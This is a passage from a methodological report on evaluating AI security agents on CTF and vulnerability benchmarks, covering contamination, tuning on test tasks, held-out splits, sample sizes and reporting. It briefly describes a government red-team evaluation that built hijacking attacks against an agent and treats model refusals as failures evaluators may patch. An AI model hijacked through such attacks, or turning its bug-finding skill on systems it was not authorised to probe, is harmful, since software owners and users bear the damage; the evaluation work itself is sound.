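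All four cells are filled here, but the two sets of tasks have little in common. CTFAgent's advantage was 5 points on NYU CTF Bench and 15 points on picoCTF, so the formula would give an overfitting of minus 10 points. As a ratio, its advantage fell from 2.25 on NYU CTF Bench to 1.6 on picoCTF. Both differences probably arise because picoCTF, unlike NYU CTF Bench, is made for high-school students.

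InterCode-CTF would have been a better match for picoCTF 2024, since its 100 tasks come from earlier picoCTF challenges. CTFAgent solved 73 of them but only 41% of the 2024 tasks. Interpreting this 32-point drop requires scores from the same baseline on both sets, but Ji and colleagues used the InterCode scaffold on InterCode-CTF, where it solved 39 tasks, and the NYU scaffold on picoCTF 2024.

Even picoCTF 2024 may not be a fresh test if the agents attempted it after the contest, when write-ups could already have been online. On old benchmarks, a scaffold that includes a library of write-ups can also supply the solutions itself, unless the library's builders remove everything about the test tasks.

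### A steady supply of new tasks

A live contest lasts only two or three days. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a longer-lasting supply of fresh tasks by automatically converting newly published CVE entries. Several agents collect the details, write tests, build the vulnerable program and check that a known fix works. Security experts need 5 to 24 hours per vulnerability for this work, while CVE-Factory took an average of 48 minutes to rebuild each of 215 tasks that experts had already made. On 454 entries from May to December 2025, about two-thirds of its attempts passed a manual check.

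LiveCVEBench has 190 tasks from 153 repositories in 14 programming languages, and its developers keep adding to it. If a model did worse on vulnerabilities published after the model's release, that could point to contamination, but the mix of vulnerabilities also changes over time. For example, Luo and colleagues noticed that a growing share of vulnerabilities were in AI software, and these may be harder.

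LiveCVEBench is of limited use for judging a vulnerability-finding scaffold because agents have to repair a reported flaw rather than find one. Its tasks are built from public CVE entries, so they are fresh only for a scaffold frozen before the entry appeared. Luo and colleagues prefer entries with a public exploit or patch because those are easier to reproduce, but an agent with internet access could also look them up easily.

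### New vulnerabilities without a denominator

The most convincing fresh target is a bug that nobody knows about. Wang and colleagues reported 34 such vulnerabilities. Nine turned up during the CyberGym runs and had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. The other 25 came from an open-ended search in which OpenHands received the current code of 431 projects with no description of any bug. It found seven vulnerabilities with GPT-4.1 and 22 with GPT-5. Four of these were found with both models.

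These finds can't be memorised answers, so they show that the agents can discover real bugs. They don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many bugs the 431 projects contain. An agent that finds 25 might have found most of them or one in a thousand. The count also depends on how much code the agent searches, so the same agent might find twice as many bugs in twice as many projects.

The overlap between the two models' finds gives a rough estimate of how many bugs such agents can find, by a method that biologists use to count animals. GPT-5 found four of GPT-4.1's seven bugs, or 57%. If it found the same share of all the bugs such agents can find, its 22 finds would imply a total of about 39. But both models probably found the easiest bugs first, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The estimate also excludes bugs that neither model could ever find.

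The number of new vulnerabilities can also be compared with the number of crashes or the money spent, but neither ratio shows how many bugs the agent missed. GPT-5's runs produced 56 crashes, and Wang and colleagues confirmed 22 distinct new vulnerabilities among them, which gives some idea of how much checking the results need. Dividing the money spent by the number of vulnerabilities would give the cost per bug.

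Bug counts allow a comparison when two agents search the same code with the same budget. Wang and colleagues infer that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability because GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 both on the benchmark and in the open search, but two models are weak evidence for this. The comparison also used OpenHands, a general coding scaffold, so it doesn't show whether a scaffold tuned on CyberGym would keep its lead in an open search. Running the tuned scaffold and its seed on the same current projects would test this directly, even if the total number of bugs is unknown.

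DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run the AI Cyber Challenge since 2023, as Ji and colleagues mention, and its final round used targets that the teams had not seen. When organisers plant flaws in such targets, they know the total and can report what share each system finds. Planted flaws may differ from natural ones, so that share wouldn't necessarily carry over to ordinary software. A contest also ranks complete systems, so a team would have to enter its seed scaffold too to learn what tuning contributed.

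### Finding bugs without a description

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) has a fixed number of tasks but keeps the search open. Unlike in the standard CyberGym setting, the agent gets no description of the bug. Working in the program's build environment, it must find a vulnerability, write an input that triggers it and write a patch that stops the crash without breaking the program's existing tests. Finding a different bug from the intended one also counts, and a separate measure records whether the patch also stops the original crash.

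On all 920 tasks, with at most 90 minutes per task and $10 except where noted, the results were:

| Model and scaffold | Any bug found, triggered and patched | Patch also stops the original crash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code, no cost limit | 62.6% | 26.2% |

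GPT-5.4 solves two-thirds of the tasks when any bug counts and less than a quarter under the other rule. Accepting any bug is closer to what a security team wants and, unlike CyberGym's rule, doesn't penalise agents for finding real flaws. It also gives a proper success rate, the share of the 920 programs in which the agent found at least one bug, but that share depends on how many bugs those old versions contained.

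Removing the $10 budget limit raised Opus 4.6's score by almost 25 points, more than many scaffold revisions do. A comparison between a seed scaffold and a tuned one would therefore have to hold spending equal.

CyberGym-E2E could expose a scaffold that relies on names in CyberGym's bug descriptions, but the two benchmarks share other features. Both prompts state that the code contains a vulnerability, tell the agent to start with the fuzz harness, and name the sanitizers that will detect the crash.

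Maintainers had disclosed and fixed all 920 vulnerabilities before Shi and colleagues included them, so the targets aren't fresh. Some of the data comes from CyberGym, so a developer who tuned on CyberGym may have studied the same bugs.

Shi and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing scores on vulnerabilities from before and after each model's training cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 19.4% before and 18.8% after. GPT-5.2 scored 21.7% before and 13.0% after, which they describe as statistically indistinguishable. The p-value of 0.16 implies that only about 45 tasks came after GPT-5.2's cutoff. With so few, the result is compatible with no drop or with a drop of nearly 20 points. The comparison can't test for tuning, because both groups of tasks could have been public before a developer froze her scaffold.

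### How a fresh set becomes a development set

A score on fresh tasks is free of test-set tuning only if the developer froze the scaffold before seeing any results on those tasks. Suppose a developer enters a live contest, reads the logs of the failed challenges, and notices that the agent often waits forever for a program that has stopped responding. She adds a time limit and runs the agent again on the same challenges. Those challenges are now a development set, even if the contest ended only an hour ago, so only her first score counts as a score on fresh targets. The time limit would probably help on other targets too, but the second score doesn't measure how much. The same problem arises if she enters five versions and reports the best one, or revises her scaffold after reading someone else's analysis of the failures.

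The other protections are also temporary. Contestants publish write-ups soon after a contest ends, so agents can look up the solutions, and later models may be trained on them. The 176 challenges in CTFusion were fresh for GPT-4.1 in the summer of 2025, but a model trained in 2026 may have solutions to many of them in its training data.

The developer can keep the used challenges for further tuning and wait for the next contest. Her scores from the two contests won't be comparable, since a rise from 6% to 9% could just mean the second contest was easier. To measure progress, she has to run the old frozen version in the new contest alongside the revised one, but the old model may no longer be available. Lee and colleagues couldn't include Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their no-cheat test because Anthropic had already retired it.

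## How to split tasks, limit test access and report a tuned score

Developers who can't wait for the next contest can hold back part of an existing benchmark. How they should split it depends on what they want to claim from the score, because tuning on the test tasks barely weakens some claims but invalidates others.

### Three questions for one score

People use benchmark scores to answer at least three questions:

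1. What can this model do on these tasks with the best scaffold anyone has found?
2. How often will this agent succeed on a new target?
3. Which of two models is stronger?

For the first, tuning on the test tasks is legitimate. If some scaffold lets a model solve 30 of 40 tasks, the model is capable of solving those 30. The developer should still rerun the best scaffold to remove lucky successes, and check that it doesn't contain answers, since success with the solutions in the prompt doesn't show that the model can find them itself.

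An estimate for new targets is much more fragile, because it includes all of the error from adaptive overfitting. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, makes a similar distinction. It calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The same average can estimate both, but the uncertainty differs. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half of 40 tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, and attempts each task five times. The standard error is √(0.09 / 200), or 2.1 points, for benchmark accuracy and √((0.16 + 0.09/5) / 40), or 6.7 points, for generalized accuracy. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for these 40 tasks but not for the wider population of similar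 tasks. Neither standard error accounts for overfitting, so a developer who tuned on the 40 tasks can't correct for it by publishing the wider interval.

Comparing models is even harder. Suppose models A and B both score 40% with the seed scaffold, on both the benchmark and new tasks. A's developer then tunes the scaffold on the benchmark, which raises A's score to 52% on the benchmark but only 46% on new tasks.

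| Model and scaffold | Benchmark | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A, tuned | 52% | 46% |
| B, seed | 40% | 40% |
| B, if somebody tuned it equally well | 52% | 46% |

A leads by 12 points on the benchmark although the models are equally good. Testing on new tasks cuts the lead to 6 points, but that remainder still comes from the tuning that only A received. A held-out set can't remove it. Conversely, if both developers had tuned on the test tasks with equal success, both scores would be too high and the comparison would still come out right. (That is a lucky case, since one model may be better at exploiting the hints.)

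Comparing two models in the same scaffold can still be unfair, because somebody may have tuned it on only one of them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the EU, gives separate advice on generating outputs and scoring them. Evaluators should always score all models' outputs in the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on their goal, since a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what that model can do. To compare models at their best, it makes sense to tune a scaffold for each one with the same development tasks, number of versions and spending.

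### Why risk evaluators tune harder

Evaluators who test whether a model is dangerous worry most about scores that are too low. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls avoiding underestimation a key priority, and cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. A criminal group may also have months to improve a scaffold when an evaluator has only weeks. If tuning on the test tasks reveals an ability the evaluator would otherwise have missed, some inflation of the score may seem acceptable.

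US draft guidance allows for this. In January 2026, NIST opened a set of voluntary practices for comment with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats comparability and performance optimization as separate design principles and notes that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour. A company choosing a product would usually care more about typical behaviour.

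METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed a procedure that goes some way towards tuning on the test set. Evaluators improve the agent on a development set and then run it on separate test tasks, but they may still correct some failures that appear there. What they may correct depends on the type of failure:

- Spurious failures have a simple fix that should work on almost any task. Examples are ethical refusals and a bug that cuts off the instructions. Evaluators may repair these and rerun the task, continue from the point of failure, or even count the run as a success.
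- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to reduce them on the development set, but must leave any that remain in the test runs.
- With tradeoffs, a fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may avoid errors but exhaust its budget. Evaluators may patch such failures on the test set too, or else address them on the development set and accept whatever remains.

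In Turtayev and colleagues' work on InterCode-CTF, an agent had the flag but ran out of turns, which looks like a spurious failure under METR's categories. Failing for lack of a hint about one family of puzzles would be a real failure, because METR counts a failure as real when the agent lacks facts that only particular tasks require. The categories are in effect predictions about which changes will carry over to new tasks. METR called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation using them when it published them.

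METR's guidelines warn against using discretion over reruns to lower the score, because METR was also guarding against developers cheating to make their models look harmless. A company that sells a security agent has the opposite incentive, to raise the score. Suppose its agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks and fails 50. If the company labels ten of those failures spurious and reruns them, it can expect five more successes. If the ten were ordinary failures, that expected five-point gain comes only from giving the agent second attempts.

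### What a fitted score says about danger

The objection to tuning on the test tasks, even in a risk assessment, is that answers fitted to those tasks don't make a model more dangerous on new ones. For example, a prompt that lists the faulty function in each of 40 old programs would raise the score without helping anyone attack any other program.

Published guidance mostly supports this objection. The International Network warns that elicitation can produce a wrong estimate of a model's abilities by overfitting as well as by missing some of them, and describes tuning on the data used for final results as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". METR treats a much higher score on the development set as a possible sign of overfitting, and suggests also testing an agent that is less closely fitted to that set. When METR estimated how much its own elicitation helped, it used new tasks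 to avoid overfitting to the ones that had informed its scaffold. The remaining disagreement is about which failures evaluators may fix after seeing them in the test, and how much to allow for improvements that nobody has tried yet.

A test-tuned score can still be useful to a risk evaluator if it is low. Suppose a safety policy requires extra precautions once a model solves 40% of a set of tasks. If experienced engineers tune a scaffold on those tasks and reach only 25%, overfitting can't explain the low score, because it pushes scores up. The result is decent evidence that the model is below the threshold, provided the engineers tried hard. If they reach 55%, they can't tell how much of the score is due to overfitting. They might take the precautions at once and run held-out tasks to find out whether they are necessary.

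Without using the test set, evaluators can account for untried improvements by adding a safety margin. METR asks them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their margin is large enough. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat the result.

Evaluators can tune heavily and still run a clean test if they score on tasks they didn't use for tuning. In an evaluation that NIST describes, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested whether attackers could hijack an agent running an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed new attacks specifically against that model on a random subset of the tasks, then measured the success rate on held-out tasks.

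### Which tasks belong together

The International Network recommends splitting a benchmark into three sets with no tasks in common: two to five items to see how the model behaves, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. Its guidance formally excludes agent evaluations, although the Network says that many of the practices apply to them. The guidance does not specify how to allocate related tasks among the sets.

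For CyberGym, all of a project's tasks should go into the same set, because they share code and often a fuzz harness. If tasks were instead split at random, with an even chance of going into the development set, a test task from a six-task project would have a 97% chance (31 in 32) of sharing its project with at least one development task. Projects that contain copies of the same library should also go into the same set, even if they have different names.

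CTF tasks are better split by competition, since the organisers of one event often reuse puzzle types and set-ups. With an annual event like CSAW, the source of the NYU CTF Bench tasks, developers can tune on earlier years and test on later ones. This matches how they would use the agent, on tasks newer than those they tuned it on, but organisers may still reuse material from year to year.

A split by date helps with contamination only if the later tasks postdate the model's training data, and CyberGym probably has no such tasks for a 2026 model. A date split also puts a project's older bugs in the tuning set and its newer ones in the test set, which is a problem if the developer wants to make claims about unfamiliar software. But a team that maintains FFmpeg and plans to use the agent only there could reasonably split FFmpeg's bugs this way, because the agent's knowledge of the project will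 remain useful.

### How many tasks to hold out

For a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin is widest when *p* is 50%. To get it down to 5 points, a developer needs 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385 tasks. Other sizes give these margins:

| Held-out tasks | Margin at a 50% success rate |
|---|---|
| 12 (30% of Cybench) | ±28 points |
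| 20 (half of Cybench) | ±22 points |
| 385 | ±5 points |
| 452 (30% of CyberGym) | ±4.6 points |

The Network's percentages therefore work for CyberGym but leave too few test tasks on Cybench. The guidance calls them a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. depthfirst needed only 50 tasks for tuning, which left more than 1,300 for the test. A developer would do better to tune on other CTF tasks, such as the 55 development challenges of NYU CTF Bench, and keep all 40 Cybench tasks for the final score, although the margin of error would still be about 15 points.

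More runs per task help less than more tasks. Princeton's researchers ran each task five times and want repeated runs to become a standard requirement, because an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably. That is a good reason to repeat runs. For estimating success on new tasks, though, the standard error with *r* runs per task is

√((*B* + *W*/*r*) / *n*)

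where *B* is the variance between tasks and *W* the variance between runs of the same task. With the 90% and 10% tasks from the earlier example, *B* is 0.16 and *W* is 0.09. Five runs per task then give as much precision as 1.4 times as many tasks run once, at five times the cost. Repetition makes most sense when there are no more tasks to add, as on Cybench.

Measuring an improvement requires a different sample-size calculation, because both scaffolds attempt the same tasks. If one scaffold succeeds where the other fails on a quarter of the tasks, about 780 tasks are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 5 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. A gain of 10 points needs about 195. A set of 385 tasks can therefore give a reasonably precise estimate of an agent's success rate but be too small to reliably detect a modest gain from tuning.

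These figures assume independent tasks. If the tasks are related, the developer has to multiply the figures by the correction for project size given in the section on theory.

### What a test server gives away

To stop developers from tuning on the test set, an organiser can keep the tasks on a private server, limit submissions, or return less feedback. The last two help more than they may seem to. The table applies the earlier formula for bits of feedback to a set of 385 independent tasks and ten submissions. The last column shows how far the final scaffold's score could exceed its true rate, with 95% confidence, if the developer exploited the feedback perfectly.

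| Feedback on each submission | Total bits | Worst-case excess |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing before the final score | 0 | 6 points |
| Whether it beats the seed scaffold by 5 points | 10 | 11 points |
| Exact score | 86 | 29 points |
| List of tasks passed and failed | 3,850 | No useful limit |

Ordinary tuning should inflate scores far less, but the order of the rows is still informative. Yes-or-no feedback takes an organiser no extra work and reveals little, but it doesn't show developers why a change failed. Exact scores are more helpful but leak more, so organisers might use Thresholdout or the Ladder. A submission limit is also easy to add, but it works only if one team can't open several accounts. None of these measures protects a public benchmark like CyberGym, which developers can run themselves.

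A private server gives the strongest protection but is the most expensive option. At about $2 per task, one submission on 385 tasks costs $770 in model fees alone, and the organiser must also run strangers' code safely. NIST has begun to offer such a service in other fields through *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which tests models on hidden data for quantum dots, genomics and video events. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that developers who submit a model learn how it performed and how it compares with others. A server for security benchmarks would need to block internet access, or a scaffold could send the tasks to its developer. If the model runs on its maker's computers, the maker also receives every prompt, so the organiser needs an agreement on how the maker handles them.

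Smaller private sets are already in use. CAISI mixes some of CVE-Bench's public tasks with its own private tasks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Scale AI built a chemistry benchmark with the renamed centre and withheld the data, arguing that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. The argument is plausible, though Scale has a commercial interest in it.

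Keeping tasks private makes faulty ones harder to find. After somebody discovered that SWE-bench agents could read future fixes in a project's version history, outsiders used the benchmark's public logs to check how much this had affected the leaderboard, which they couldn't have done with a private benchmark. NIST suggests releasing data on a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest for testing. The released tasks can then be used for development.

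### A plan for 1,507 tasks

For a benchmark of CyberGym's size, we again assume that the ten largest projects have 50 tasks each, that the other 178 average 5.7, and that outcomes within a project have a correlation of 0.1. A team could assign projects to sets at random within each size group and run at most six tasks from any one project outside the development set, so that a few large projects don't dominate the scores.

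| Set | Projects | Large projects among them | Tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 48 | 3 | 405 |
| Selection | 40 | 2 | 227 |
| Final test | 100 | 5 | 567 |

The correction for related tasks is 1 + (5.7 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.47, so the 567 final tasks give about as much precision as 385 independent ones, which is enough for the desired margin of error of 5 points. The cap leaves 308 tasks unused. They can't go into the development set because they share code with tasks in the other two sets.

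The work then proceeds as follows:

1. Before tuning, the team finds out where its seed scaffold came from. If an earlier developer tuned it on all of CyberGym, the final test isn't fully held out, even if nobody on the team has seen those tasks.
2. The engineers write 20 versions and run each on 60 development tasks, for 1,200 runs. They may read every log and change anything.
3. They run the five most promising versions on the selection set, for 1,135 runs. A script returns only the total scores. If two versions disagree on a quarter of the tasks, the difference between them has a standard error of about 4 points, so the team agrees beforehand to take the cheapest version within 4 points of the best.
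4. They freeze that version, record the date, and write down which technical faults will justify a rerun. The rule applies to both scaffolds and doesn't depend on whether a run succeeded.
5. They run the frozen scaffold and the seed scaffold once on each final task, for 1,134 runs. The seed gets the same computing budget per task.

That makes about 3,470 runs, or roughly $7,000 at $2 each. Models that reason at length would cost several times more. A team comparing two models would repeat the tuning, selection and testing for each, under the same limits.

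Suppose the tuned scaffold solves 52% of the final tasks and the seed scaffold solves 40%, a gain of 12 points with a margin of about 5. The gain should carry over to other CyberGym projects. It may not carry over to new software, because the final tasks have the same format as the rest and the model may have seen all of these bugs in training. To support a claim about new software, the team would also run both frozen scaffolds on vulnerabilities disclosed after the freeze and make the four-cell comparison.

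If the engineers read the final logs and start another round of tuning, they need a new final test. The 308 unused tasks can't serve as that test because they come from only seven projects, 44 from each, and on the same assumptions are equivalent to about 58 independent tasks.

### What the report should state

The International Network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, why they chose the final ones, and whether each log comes from debugging, development or the final test. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets a general standard, that readers should get enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. For a tuned security agent, that means at least six items:

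- **Tasks inspected.** The report should identify every task whose result or log influenced the scaffold, including tasks behind any prompts borrowed from others. Readers can then check for related tasks in the test set.
- **Configurations tried.** The best of three versions is a very different result from the best of 300, so the number must include failures and abandoned ideas.
- **Selection rule.** Readers need to know which scores decided the winner, and whether the team settled the rule before seeing them.
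- **Seed score.** The report should give the seed scaffold's result on the same held-out tasks.
- **Compute.** The report should give attempts, tokens, time and cost per task for both scaffolds, along with the total spent on tuning.
- **Freeze date.** Together with the exact model version and its training cutoff, this shows which targets were fresh.
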